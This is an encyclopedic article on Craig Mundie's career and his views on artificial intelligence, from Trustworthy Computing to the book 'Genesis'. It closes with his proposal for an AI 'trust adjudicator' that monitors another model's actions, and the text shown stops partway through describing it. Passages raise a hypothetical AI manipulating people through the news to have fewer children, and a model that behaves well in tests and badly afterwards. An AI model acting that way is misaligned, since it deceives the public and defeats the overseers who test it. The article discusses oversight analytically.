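# Craig Mundie's views on artificial intelligence, from Microsoft to "Genesis"

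## Mundie's career and his statements on computing before "Genesis"

Craig Mundie (born 1949) is an American computer engineer and executive who ran research and long-term strategy at Microsoft and later turned to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). With Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, he wrote "Genesis" (2024), a book about how people might live with machines more capable than themselves. In debates about such machines, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.

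Mundie took a master's degree in information theory and computer science at Georgia Tech. In 1982 he co-founded Alliant Computer Systems, and he became its chief executive. The company built parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors working at once. Alliant filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and Mundie joined Microsoft the same year to start its work on computing outside the PC, in handheld devices, cars and television. He was chief research and strategy officer from 2006 to 2012. When Bill Gates gave up his daily role in 2008, Mundie and the software architect Ray Ozzie jointly took over the company's technical direction, according to *Craig Mundie’s Cloud Vision* (Naone, 2008). From 2012 until he retired in 2014, Mundie advised the chief executive.

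*Craig Mundie*, a biography on the website of Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, says he also served for ten years on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), under three administrations, and for eight on President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to the biography, he still advises Microsoft on strategy, so he has a stake in the industry when he talks about AI companies.

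Mundie's products were less successful than his career. flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a hostile post on a personal blog, lists Windows CE, the Pocket PC, the Auto PC and WebTV as dead, and points out that Microsoft missed mobile phones, search and social networks while he was in charge of strategy. The blogger concedes that the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, overruled some strategy advice. The product failures are also weak evidence that Mundie's forecasts were wrong, since pocket computers and cars full of software did arrive, mostly from other companies.

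### Trustworthy Computing

Mundie's first major public subject at Microsoft was trust in computing. His *Trusted Computing Forum 2001* (Mundie, 2001), from November of that year, gave the first public account of what became the company's Trustworthy Computing initiative. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (Microsoft, 2022) that Mundie wanted the company to concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices, and that Gates "was sold on it". Gates sent all staff a memo about the initiative in January 2002. Few people had paid attention to it before then, according to *Microsoft Security Efforts Just the Beginning* (Fisher, 2002).

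In Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at (Almost) One Year* (2002), Mundie said the aim was computing that people could take for granted like water or electricity. He thought the industry might need "a decade or more" to get there.

He explained his reasoning at greatest length in a speech that November. Mundie (2002), in *Trustworthy Computing*, described a dispute he found when he took charge of security and privacy. Privacy advocates dreamed of perfect anonymity, while security people saw anonymity as the problem because they could neither trace nor deter an attacker they could not identify. He said the two positions were irreconcilable when taken to the extreme, so he asked instead what would make people comfortable enough to use a system at all.

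Part of his answer was that Microsoft earned revenue only when customers bought again, so it added many new features to tempt them. After some twenty years, its software held many features that most people never used, and the ones nobody managed became security holes. The remedy was to switch such features off by default. Microsoft also stopped all development of Windows for about two months to retrain its staff and examine the code. Mundie put the cost at about $100 million.

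Mundie argued that cyberspace would be stable only when a society's mores, the deterrent effect of its laws and its technical defences were in balance, and that the industry was working almost entirely on the defences. He wanted as much effort to go into policy. He also worried that regulators, who always arrive late, might then slow the industry down.

Mundie said the initiative would have succeeded when people stopped thinking about these problems and journalists stopped writing about them. By that test, it has not succeeded. Six years later, Scott Charney, who then ran the initiative, wrote that its first two big efforts had fallen short of their goals, as BetaNews' *Microsoft's 'trust' chief steers his company back toward Trusted model* reported. When the programme turned ten, Mundie sent staff a new memo that extended it to devices and online services, according to Microsoft's *Trustworthy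 computing at 10 Years*.

### Parallel processors and "natural" interfaces

By 2007 he was talking mostly about hardware. For decades programs had run faster each year simply because processors did. *WinHEC 2007 Day 1* (BetaNews, 2007) reports that Mundie told a conference of hardware makers this had ended. He said clock speed (how many cycles a processor runs per second) would not exceed 3 gigahertz even in the coming "manycore" era, when each chip would hold many processors. Programmers would therefore have to divide their work among processors, the same problem Alliant had faced. *Microsoft's Mundie Muses on Future of Computing* (Boulton, 2008) reports that in April 2008 he predicted parallel programming would bring new modes of computing within several years. His 3-gigahertz ceiling proved too low, but he was right about the move toward parallel computing, which the chips that train today's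 AI rely on.

In a speech of about 2009, *Remarks by Craig Mundie, chief research and strategy officer for Microsoft*, Mundie said he expected cheap machines 10 to 100 times more powerful to start reaching the market by "maybe 2012 or so". He thought a "natural user interface" might use the extra power, which would be more than enough to run ordinary programs a little faster. The year before, at MIT, he had said that such an interface would replace the graphical one of windows and icons, in remarks quoted by Softpedia's *The Next Context Centered User Engagement Model*. In another speech from about 2009, transcribed in *Craig Mundie: Cornell University*, he told students that the computer "becomes a bit more like a person", able to see, listen, speak and understand, and so opens computing to billions of people who could not use it before. His example was a motion-sensing camera for the Xbox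 game console.

Computers still use windows and icons. People can now converse with them, but this came about a decade later than Mundie predicted, through language models trained on enormous amounts of text. In these speeches, Mundie described human-like computers as a better way to give machines orders, and did not yet suggest that they might reason better than the people using them.

### A driver's licence for the internet

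Mundie returned to the subject of anonymity at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2010. He said that driving requires a licence, insurance and a car that has passed a test, according to iTnews' *Microsoft’s Mundie calls for mandatory ‘internet drivers licences’*. He proposed something similar online, with separate credentials for people, devices and programs.

The word "mandatory" appears in the headline and the reporter's summary, but not in any of the quoted remarks. In *Microsoft's Police State Vision*, a message to a mailing list, Levin (2010) complained that the press had emphasised the sound bite over the substance, and recommended the account of a journalist who had been in the room. Her article in Time, *Driver's licenses for the Internet*, reported that Mundie distinguished places where people can remain anonymous, such as a street, from places where they must identify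 themselves, such as a bank vault.

His remarks that October are consistent with her account. Mundie (2010) told the World Policy Conference that people should be able to present strong credentials for specific transactions, while a "Wild, Wild West part of the Internet" would remain where attribution is harder. He also wanted a body somewhat like the World Health Organisation for computer epidemics. He said that officials can quarantine a traveller with a fever at an airport, but that there are no consistent rules for when anyone may disconnect an infected machine from the network.

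The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought the whole approach hopeless. He argued in *Anonymity and the Internet* that there will always be anonymity online, and that attempts to abolish it will fail and then need police-state measures to back them up. He added a note that counted Mundie among those who wanted to abolish it, which seems unfair because Mundie would have left the street anonymous. The practical objection is harder to answer. Mundie's main worry was botnets, networks of computers that criminals have taken over from their owners, and a computer in a botnet would carry its owner's valid licence while it attacked a bank.

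### "Privacy Pragmatism" and the data wrapper

Mundie's most detailed proposal before his AI years concerned personal data. He presented an early version at a conference in October 2013, where he said that technology now observed people "in increasingly intimate ways", according to eWeek's *Microsoft’s Mundie* (2013). Time reported that he compared this to the early credit card, when people worried that banks could see their purchases, then decided that the convenience was worth it. The full version, "Privacy Pragmatism", appeared in Foreign Affairs in spring 2014.

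Privacy law since 1980 had concentrated on the moment of collection, when a company asks for consent. Mundie thought that this moment had lost its meaning. Phones, tollbooths and shop cameras gather data without asking, and where companies do ask, hardly anyone reads the terms. He cited a program whose 5,700-word agreement let its maker use customers' computers to generate Bitcoins. Strict limits on collection also have a cost, in his view, because some data turn out to be useful for purposes nobody foresaw. Medical researchers, for example, had drawn on 3.2 million patient records that a health-care company had kept for other reasons. He therefore wanted the law to govern what people do with data, and he described a mechanism:

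1. When personal data first come into existence, software encloses them in a "wrapper" of metadata, a label that states the permitted uses without necessarily revealing the content.
2. A program that wants the data must get approval to unwrap them. Approval depends on a combination of verified identities: the application, the computer it runs on and the role of the person using it. An epidemiologist might open a set of health records on a university's system, while an actuary who wanted the same records to set insurance prices could not.
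3. Regulators audit every application that uses personal data. Serious misuse counts as a crime akin to fraud, since a company could treat a fine as a cost of doing business.
4. People can change their preferences later, or hand the choices over to a watchdog organisation that they trust.

Mundie's model was digital rights management, the locks that film and music companies put on their files. He had been thinking along these lines for more than a decade. In the November 2002 speech, he described data tagged with their own rights. The architecture would guarantee that the rights always travelled with the data, so that nobody had to rely on each programmer to handle the data properly.

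*Data Minding*, a reply to the essay in the same magazine, raises the main objection, which is that nobody can abuse or lose data that was never collected. Mundie's remedies mostly work after the event, when the harm is very difficult to undo, and most leaks never come to light. *Data Minding* also notes that people had proposed wrappers many times in the previous decade without much success, probably because they are hard to make work.

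Mundie himself had given one reason in a 2002 speech, when he said that a determined person could easily defeat the rights management of the day by altering the software underneath it. He said a strong guarantee would require new security hardware in every computer, which Microsoft was then developing with chip makers. The 2014 essay relies on criminal penalties instead of hardware, and penalties do nothing about a copy that nobody detects. *Data Minding* is more convincing on this point, at least for data that a company has no pressing reason to hold. But it does not show that a label limiting the use of data would be worthless when a hospital must hold that data anyway, and such a label would still be worth having.

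Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, called the push to regulate only the use of data a lobbying effort by American business, and guessed that companies expected to loosen the rules on use once they had the data. He cited Mundie's essay and a PCAST report as examples. Bedoya and Vladeck, in a comment to the US government, cite the same two documents and quote the report's advice to focus more on "the actual uses of big data". Mundie sat on PCAST, so the report is not fully independent support for his essay.

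### "Human biology is too complicated for humans"

In October 2019 Mundie spoke at COSM, a technology conference hosted by the futurist George Gilder. According to Mind Matters' *Machines Will Soon Know Better Than Your Doctor*, he said that human biology is too complicated for humans but not for machines. He said AGI systems would build a computer facsimile of each patient, far too complex for a physician to follow, and the patient would be "completely understood". He expected machines to match human capacity "in the next ten years".

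His evidence came from games and language models. He said that people had spent 3,000 years learning the board game Go and then lost to a machine that taught itself. He also said that systems with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) were already producing better ideas than humans, without human help. Gilder asked whether this was creativity or problem-solving. Mundie conceded that it was "not creativity per se" but said the new machines would still go beyond human ability.

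William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who also spoke at the conference, was unconvinced. He said people had been showing off hand-picked demonstrations since the 1960s, with little fundamental progress towards AGI. He also raised the file-drawer problem, in which a few of millions of machine-written texts are bound to make sense and the audience never sees the rest. The article also quotes an earlier warning from the statistician Gary Smith that skill at board games is nothing like the judgement needed to take a job or buy a house. Mind Matters belongs to the conference's sponsor, a centre that exists partly to defend human exceptionalism, which helps explain its choice of critics. Mundie had an interest too, as a director of the Institute for Systems Biology.

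Later evidence has gone against the sceptics' general point. In late 2026 language models do research-level mathematics and long programming jobs, which a lucky selection of samples cannot explain. The medical claim is harder to judge. Mundie repeated it in 2023 to the magazine Worth, whose profile of him cites AlphaFold as support. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, has clearly done biology at a scale that people could not, predicting the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, whereas decades of laboratory work had revealed about 194,000.

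Predicting a protein's shape falls far short of modeling a patient. As of late 2026, AI helps find drugs and handles some narrow clinical tasks under supervision, but no known system amounts to the complete working model of one person that Mundie described. His comparison with Go leaves out part of the difficulty. A Go program can play itself millions of times because the rules are exact and each game takes very little computing, but a medical system needs measurements from real bodies, and human trials take years however capable the system is. Mundie's premise that the whole of human biology exceeds any one human mind seems right, but it doesn't imply that machines will soon have the data to do better, and he said little about that in his talk.

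### From computing to the governance of AI

Mundie's interest in controlling such machines grew out of two connections, to Kissinger and to OpenAI. He tells the story in Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast episode *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human* (2026). He and Schmidt had helped put AI on the programme of the Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of politicians and executives. Kissinger sat through the discussion and was "really struck by the profound implications" of machines that would exceed human capabilities. He spent a year or more educating himself. After a couple of years he began a book with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT. The book, "The Age of AI", came out in 2021, so the meeting must have taken place some years earlier.

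After leaving Microsoft, Mundie began working with several companies, including Sam Altman's OpenAI "in its early years". He says that this work made him ask how people should deal with superintelligent machines, but he does not say what he advised Altman to do. The magazine Worth reports that he "played a role facilitating agreement" between Microsoft and OpenAI. The phrase is the magazine's own and comes without details, in a profile that also advertises the magazine's conference. The claim is plausible, given whom he knew, but it does not show how much he mattered to the deal.

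Kissinger asked Mundie to edit "The Age of AI". Mundie did, and told Kissinger that the book helped people see the benefits and risks but "doesn't tell them what to do about it". Kissinger replied that the two of them should write the next book, which became "Genesis".

Most newspaper readers learned of Mundie's views on AI from his friend Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist. In March 2023 Friedman described a private demonstration of GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model, which Mundie had been testing before its release. The Irish Times also ran the column, as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once as AI hits* (2023). Mundie had the model summarise the mission of Planet Word in 400 words, then in 200, then in Arabic, in Mandarin, as a Shakespearean sonnet and as a poem whose lines began with successive letters of the alphabet. Each version took seconds. He called the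 technology "mankind's greatest invention to date" and expected it to lead towards a form of AGI. According to Friedman, he also asked how anyone could govern tools that private companies controlled and that might become weapons in every field.

Friedman could hardly sleep that night. The evening was weak evidence about AI, since a fluent sonnet about a museum is little guide to AI in biology or war. The two men were also not independent of each other, since Mundie sits on the board of Planet Word, which Friedman's wife runs. flyingpenguin fairly complains that Friedman, who calls Mundie his technology "tutor", has no independent way to check what Mundie tells him.

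Mundie's commercial ties matter more when he discusses policy. He told Worth that it is hard to think through regulations "before you've built anything", and applauded Altman's decision to release models to the public while they were powerful "but not yet truly dangerous". This argument has merit, because wide use exposes faults that laboratory testing misses. It also supports letting OpenAI keep selling its product, and Mundie had advised the company and was still advising Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

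## The argument of "Genesis" and the forecasts that go with it

"Genesis" came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. Mundie's complaint that "The Age of AI" did not tell people what to do was a little unfair, although the book's advice was too general to build anything from. According to *La era de la Inteligencia Artificial y nuestro futuro humano* (Esnaola Galán, 2024), a review of the Spanish edition, the book called for computer scientists, soldiers, politicians and philosophers to work out an ethics of AI together, and for nations to reach an understanding.

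"Genesis" argues that machines learn faster than people and across every field, so they will find truths that people cannot follow. It argues that AI will then stop being a tool and become something like a new species, and that people will have to choose between making AI more like themselves and making themselves more like AI.

Mundie's part in *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) is hard to separate from his co-authors'. The title page also credits a fourth writer, Eleanor Runde. According to Losey's review, *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025), Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Mundie and Schmidt completed the manuscript after Kissinger's death.

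In his foreword, which also opens the Czech edition of *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2025), the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, attributes the book's optimism to Mundie and Schmidt and its warnings to Kissinger. This division seems too simple. In Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), Schmidt worries that people will either worship the new intelligence or fight a war against it. Mundie told Salvi (2024), in *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*, that many of the tools that improve lives can also do harm. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, attributes different views on treaties to the three men but doesn't show how he knows, so Mundie's own interviews are a safer guide to what he thinks.

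### Machines that know every field

Mundie's argument starts with how much faster computers run than the brain. He told Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast that the brain's circuits run at about 30 hertz (cycles per second) and computers at gigahertz (billions of cycles per second), a ratio he put at 10 to the seventh or eighth. The arithmetic is right, since one gigahertz divided by 30 hertz is about 33 million, and three gigahertz gives 100 million. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024), the book has a similar figure, with the average AI supercomputer 120 million times faster than the brain, which 3.6 gigahertz divided by 30 hertz would also give.

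But clock rate does not measure speed of learning. An office PC in 2005 ran at about three gigahertz without learning anything. Learning speed also depends on how much a system does in each cycle, and Mundie concedes that the brain does a great deal at once. It depends too on how much a learner gets from each example, and people get far more. A child learns to talk from some tens of millions of words, whereas developers train language models on trillions.

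Mundie's better argument in the same interview is that people take in information slowly through their eyes and ears, while a machine can quickly absorb the writings and images that people have spent decades digitising. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need over 200,000 years to get through ten trillion words, which a model can process in months. So machines do learn more than any person in a given time, though they learn less from each page.

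This makes every such machine a polymath, an expert in many fields. Mundie says that breakthroughs often come when one mind combines ideas from several fields, and that a machine combines everything it has learned whenever it answers a question. A group of specialists cannot easily do the same, he says, because the amount of communication needed grows as the square of the number of people. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

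Real organisations avoid most of that communication. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 links, a tenth as many as if everyone talked to everyone else. But two specialists in different teams may each hold half of an answer and never meet. Mundie therefore overstates how much communication large groups need, but he is right that they miss things. Machines have some of the same problem, because developers now split big jobs among many AI agents, which also have to pass information to one another.

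### Answers that people cannot follow

Mundie expects that machines combining more knowledge than a human brain can hold will have insights that people cannot reach. Even if a machine tried to explain them, he says, "we might not understand". *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, an earlier essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, already said that advanced AI produces results without explaining why. Kissinger had asked in 2018 whether such results might return people to a premodern deference to authority. Mundie is more optimistic, and says the machines' greatest gift is discoveries that humans would never have made.

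His example is again Go, and DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaGo Zero. He says that within weeks it had tried more games than all of humanity in history, which is almost certainly wrong, since the program played about 29 million games in 40 days and tens of millions of people play Go. More seriously, the example partly counts against him. As he says himself, Go players now study the machine's games and get new ideas from them. They can follow much of what it found, though they often cannot say why a move is good except that the program wins with it. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can discover things without human teaching, which is a weaker claim than the one Mundie needs.

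People are used to answers in medicine that they can check but cannot explain. "The Age of AI" treated halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI, as a turning point, according to Esnaola Galán. The researchers could not fully explain why their model had picked it, but they could test it on bacteria, and they later worked out how it kills them. Doctors have also used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work.

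The premise is more worrying when nobody can check the answer in time, and Kissinger's fear of unexplained authority seems best founded in those cases. A Go move leads to a win or a loss within hours, but the results of an AI's recommendation on a pension system or a military posture may take decades to appear. By then it may be impossible to tell what the alternative would have done.

Mundie thinks science will change in any case. Machines may propose the hypotheses, test many of them by simulation, and, once they have robot bodies, run the physical experiments too. His host recalled the book's suggestion that people might then go to universities to try to understand what AI has produced.

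### The "new species"

Mundie divides the relationship between people and AI into three stages. In the first, AI is a tool, like every earlier invention. In the second, coexistence, people recognise that they have created a new species that "just isn't biological". In the third, co-evolution, people and machines change together. He places the present mostly in the first stage and thinks the second is beginning as AI gains agency. He defined agency in an interview with Thoman in *AI Will Transform the World* as the ability to make one's own decisions and act on them.

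Mundie calls AI a "species" because he expects it to be more intelligent than people and to act on its own. An "agent" could do both, so it isn't obvious what "species" adds. In biology, a species is a population whose members reproduce and pass on their traits, but a company decides when to copy or retrain an AI system and can switch it off.

The word "species" suggests that AI will have lasting interests of its own, and that people will have to settle terms with it as one society does with another, but those claims need an argument. The practical conclusion Mundie drew for Thoman was that society should impose rules on AI rather than trust each developer's best efforts, and that conclusion follows from AI's agency alone. "Species" also draws attention away from the owners of AI systems. Mundie complains that people talk like victims of machines that "didn't arrive on a spaceship", and he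 notes that developers still control the algorithms and the training material. The word would fit better if AI systems came to copy and redesign themselves without anyone's permission, and Mundie says that machines are well on the way to improving themselves.

*Genesis* takes a less definite position. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a passage in which Mundie and his co-authors doubt that AI can have dignity, because AIs "are not born, do not die" and have no natural inclinations. They suggest treating AIs, philosophically, "like literary characters". In another passage, which Losey quotes, they allow that a future AI might belong to a separate category with a dignity of its own. The two passages are compatible if the first is about present systems. Even so, the claim that AIs are not born and do not die fits poorly with calling them a species.

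### "More like them" or "more like us"

"Genesis" says one question must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" It discusses brain implants and genetic changes that would help people keep up with machines. In passages quoted by The Washington Times, it warns that hereditary redesign could split humanity into several lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others", and leave people dependent on a "foreign" intelligence. The book calls extreme redesign generally undesirable and favors making the machines more human.

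Someone must then decide which humans the machines should resemble. "Genesis" says no single culture should expect to dictate morality to the rest, so machines would have to learn different rules for each country and ideally for each user. This doesn't settle what a machine should do when its work affects two countries with opposite rules.

Mundie is more open to changing people than the book is. When Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast asked him about the choice, he called the wish to make AI behave like us a "natural tendency" and asked whether humans would really decide that they are already all they can be. He expects something to come after Homo sapiens, and expects people to design it. He gave three possible outcomes:

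1. One intellect so far exceeds the other that the relationship becomes "irrelevant, immaterial or worse". This is the existential threat that people read about.
2. The two live in lasting symbiosis. Mundie's examples are people and dogs, and the closer partnership of pilot fish and whales.
3. The two merge into a hybrid. Doctors already repair genetic defects and replace lost hearing, and he thinks a century of such progress might take ten years.

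Mundie says these are the only possible outcomes, but they leave out how power is divided among people. Ferguson's foreword lists six scenarios from the book. In one, the companies that own AI gain enough economic, military and political power to dominate everyone else, which could happen even if the machines stayed perfectly obedient.

In the second outcome, people and machines would each have to do something for the other, as pilot fish and whales do. But if machines can do all the thinking and, with robots, most of the physical work, as Mundie expects, they may not need anything from people. People would then depend on the machines' goodwill, roughly as a dog depends on its owner's. Merging avoids this only if the human part still adds something, and Mundie does not say what that would be.

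### Dignity and work

Mundie says that people have always drawn dignity from work, including raising children, and that they will have to rethink this. He expects AI to make intelligence a cheap commodity before robots do the same to labour, so junior office jobs will go first. He thinks AI and robots will eventually displace workers in every class of work, and that the displacement could be "quite severe". He is frustrated that the news is full of preparations for hurricanes and wars but has almost nothing about preparing for this displacement.

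*Genesis* is calmer, and treats the loss of paid work as less of a worry than the risk that many people will become passive consumers of AI-made content. It argues that we already know how people live when they have what they want without working: "We call them the rich and the retired." It predicts that most people, given time, will stay active and work for pleasure and pride.

The comparison leaves out that the rich have assets and the retired have pensions, while a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job has neither. The prediction is, however, conditional on society building "the needed systems for distribution", among other things.

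Mundie expects the gains from AI to spread, as they did with electricity and the PC. When factories first got electric motors, he says, owners used one big motor to drive the old belts and pulleys, and only later put a small motor on each machine. Likewise, he expects a few companies to own the large AI models and millions of developers to make their living by building applications on them. But unlike Windows, an AI model can write applications itself. If it is expert in every field, as Mundie argues, its owner can have it do much of what those developers would have sold.

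### Reviews

Most of the friendly reviewers liked the book for its questions. DigFin's review, *Genesis*, recommends it as a guide to "what-ifs", but notes that the two former technology executives among its authors say nothing about AI's business prospects or the use of other people's work to train it. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, found the book most interesting on cooperation between states. He describes its proposals for an international body to license AI production and a joint US–China protocol, and asks how such a body would punish violators and why other countries would accept second place for ever. The authors have only a partial answer. They admit that a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort", and give humanity a decade "at most" to get things right.

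Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* (2024) was the harshest. The reviewer called the book "warmed-over", short of evidence and too quick to pass over AI's limitations, and dismissed its advice to develop AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions" as a vague cop-out. The complaint about limitations has held up poorly, given what AI systems could do by late 2026. The complaint about evidence still holds, because *Genesis* relies mostly on historical analogy. The reviewer is half right about vagueness. *Genesis* does propose licensing and country-specific rules, and Mundie has a detailed design for checking what AI systems do, but a reader would find little guidance on how to write the rules.

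Bayesian Investor also found the book abstract, and could not tell whether it considers extinction worse than the end of democracy. According to The Washington Times, "Genesis" does say it would be better for no AI surpassing human intellect to emerge unless it is properly aligned with humanity. The blogger also complained that the book's descriptions of current AI were out of date on publication, which is hard to dispute because Kissinger finished his part in late 2023.

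Kirkus, which found the book's insights "astute if often oddball", thought readers might be puzzled by the talk of a golden age without poverty or the need to work. The authors are less sure of this golden age than the review implies, and DigFin quotes them asking how, exactly, AI would end poverty. Kirkus also felt that the long section on leisure addressed a problem few people argue about. Trevor Quirk evidently disagrees. His essay "Perplexity" (The Hedgehog Review, July 2025), listed among the reviews on Bunk's *Genesis* page, asks why technology's promise to relieve drudgery is "not enough". The authors, who worry about passivity, would probably reply that people also need something worth doing, which a machine that removes drudgery does not supply.

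### Fusion, quantum computers and abundance

Mundie's hopes for abundance depend on forecasts about other technologies, and he has put rough dates on several. Most come from the podcast released in March 2026. He probably recorded it around the end of 2025, since the host mentions a graduation ceremony the week before and Mundie describes an October 2024 essay as about a year old.

He said that fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, will arrive commercially "in the next few years", although the US government still expects it to take 20 or 30. He is involved in a fusion project, which he did not name, so he has a stake in the outcome. No fusion plant had sold electricity when he spoke. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction after its lasers put 2.05 into the fuel, but the lasers drew about 300 from the grid. A commercial plant has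 to produce more energy than it draws, run almost continuously and compete on price. Others share Mundie's optimism, including the company Helion, which has agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028. It is too soon, in December 2026, to judge his forecast, but his earlier predictions about computing were usually right about the direction of change and tended to expect it too early.

Mundie calls the problem of powering AI a "red herring" because he expects fusion power. His own account of the American grid makes this difficult to accept. He said that a new power plant waits an average of seven years for a connection, so a fusion plant completed in 2029 might not reach the grid until 2036. He approves of companies avoiding the wait by generating power at the data centre, which they are doing with gas turbines. He may well be right that a shortage of electricity will not stop AI, but in the near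 term the reason is gas, which does nothing to ease the climate worries that he told Thoman fusion would address.

Mundie also expects "utility scale" quantum computers by the end of the decade. These machines would use quantum effects to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot manage, and he hopes they will open up parts of physical science that have been out of reach. He did not define "utility scale", but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, uses it for a machine whose results are worth more than it costs to run. DARPA is investigating whether anyone can build one by 2033, and IBM has promised a large error-corrected machine for 2029. Mundie's date is ambitious but in line with what some builders say, and it is too early to judge whether he is right.

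His longest-range forecast, from the interview with Thoman, is that within 30 to 50 years there will be no technological reason for today's problems with climate, energy and food to persist. This is arguably already true of food. The world grows enough to feed everyone, but hundreds of millions of people go hungry because of poverty and war.

Ferguson's foreword contains a similar warning about energy. Nuclear fission has worked for more than seventy years, yet its share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5% in 1996 to 8.6% in 2022, partly because governments overreacted to a few accidents. Mundie accepts that people with plenty might still choose to fight, and his forecast covers only the technology. That makes the forecast very hard to refute, since he could blame a famine in 2070 on politics.

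## The proposal that AI should govern AI

Mundie believes that people will need AI to keep other AI under control, and he traces the idea to his time advising OpenAI. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), an edited interview, he said he had started working with OpenAI about six years earlier, mostly on long-term policy. He kept asking what alignment meant and how anyone would achieve it. "A couple of us", he said, quickly concluded that they saw no way to keep AIs aligned "unless you used an AI to do it". In 2026 he said on Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast that the other person was Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

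If Mundie's dates are right, these conversations took place in 2019 or 2020, since Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Amodei does not seem to have described them publicly. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI had believed that more computing power would keep improving the models, and that scaling them up was not enough without "alignment or safety". This fits Mundie's account but does not show whether Amodei thought that only an AI could provide the safety.

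Amodei had already worked on a similar idea in "AI safety via debate", a 2018 paper he wrote with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. The paper proposed that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, so that a person could judge answers too difficult to check alone. So Amodei probably didn't need Mundie to tell him that AI could help supervise AI. But the paper kept a human judge, whereas in Mundie's version an AI decides.

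Mundie says that Amodei then tried to build the idea into his own AI by giving it a constitution. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in December 2022 as "Constitutional AI". They gave a language model a short list of principles. The model answered harmful requests, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the principles better. Those choices replaced human judgements about which answers were harmful. AI therefore supervised AI under rules that people had written, but only during training. Mundie wants a separate AI to check each action a model takes while it is in use.

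In September 2025 Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, gave Mundie's first principle as "Only AI can regulate AI", and compared human oversight of a drone fleet to a dog regulating the New York Stock Exchange. The wording is Friedman's, though he says he relied heavily on Mundie's thinking. The stock exchange is an awkward example because it already controls fast machines with a very simple rule. Trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, and a simple program could apply that rule. Overseeing fast machines requires automation, but the automation need not be intelligent. A regulator needs intelligence when it has to interpret meaning, for example to decide whether a message is fraudulent. AI agents raise many questions of that kind, so Mundie is probably right that AI must do much of the checking, but he hasn't shown that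 it must do all of it.

### Why Mundie talks about trust

Mundie told Thoman that safety and alignment, "if you distill it all down", are about trust. Part of his reason is the premise of "Genesis" that machines will reach conclusions people cannot follow. People would then have to decide whether to rely on the machine, much as they decide whether to rely on a doctor. He told Marketplace that people must trust AI as much as they come to trust other humans.

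His other reason concerns trade. In an interview with Starling Insights, which covers culture and conduct in companies, he said governments and academics had treated AI too narrowly, as a problem of controls and regulation. He asked people to imagine the disputes over TikTok and Huawei, two Chinese companies whose products American officials distrust, "on steroids". He said a country that can only ban what it doesn't trust is on a path to autarky, where it trades with nobody.

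"Trust" covers something that "alignment" leaves out. A Chinese device might do exactly what its maker intended and still be dangerous to an American buyer, if the maker was hostile. But people can also trust a machine that doesn't deserve it, and a persuasive machine could encourage them to. Someone still has to solve the old alignment problem of finding out whether the machine behaves as it should.

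Thoman asked Mundie what would stop an AI worried about global warming from manipulating people, through the news media, into having fewer children. Mundie replied that it depends on the rules the AI feels obliged to follow or that society imposes on it. In his view, society should set the rules, rather than each developer.

Mundie's complaint about developers is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's constitution, however good its contents, because a company wrote it and can change it. He went further when he told Marketplace that examining models, or having "guidelines that are written by humans", would not be sufficient. His own scheme also depends on rules written by humans, since it uses the laws of each country. But a machine would apply those laws to every action, so a model that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would still be checked.

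### The trust adjudicator

Mundie calls the checking machine a trust adjudicator. Friedman's column describes its purpose and the order in which it would consult different kinds of rules. More of the engineering appears in a mailing-list post, where MacFie, in *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, quotes a passage without saying who spoke or where. The speaker is almost certainly Mundie, probably at a talk that he and Friedman gave at Stanford in January 2026. Together the two sources give this procedure:

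1. The participating countries build one mechanism together. Each country chooses "proxies" who enter its rules on its own page of "a giant curated wiki". Nobody has to negotiate with anybody else about what a page contains.
2. The adjudicator encloses an existing AI like a wrapper. It sees each input and the output that the AI is attempting to produce.
3. It finds the rules of the country in whose "virtual sovereign environment" the AI is operating.
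4. It first applies positive law, the written law that the state has enacted, such as the prohibitions on theft and fraud. Where no written law applies, it turns to doxa, beliefs about right conduct that a community shares without having written them into law. Friedman's examples include honesty, fairness and respect for human life.
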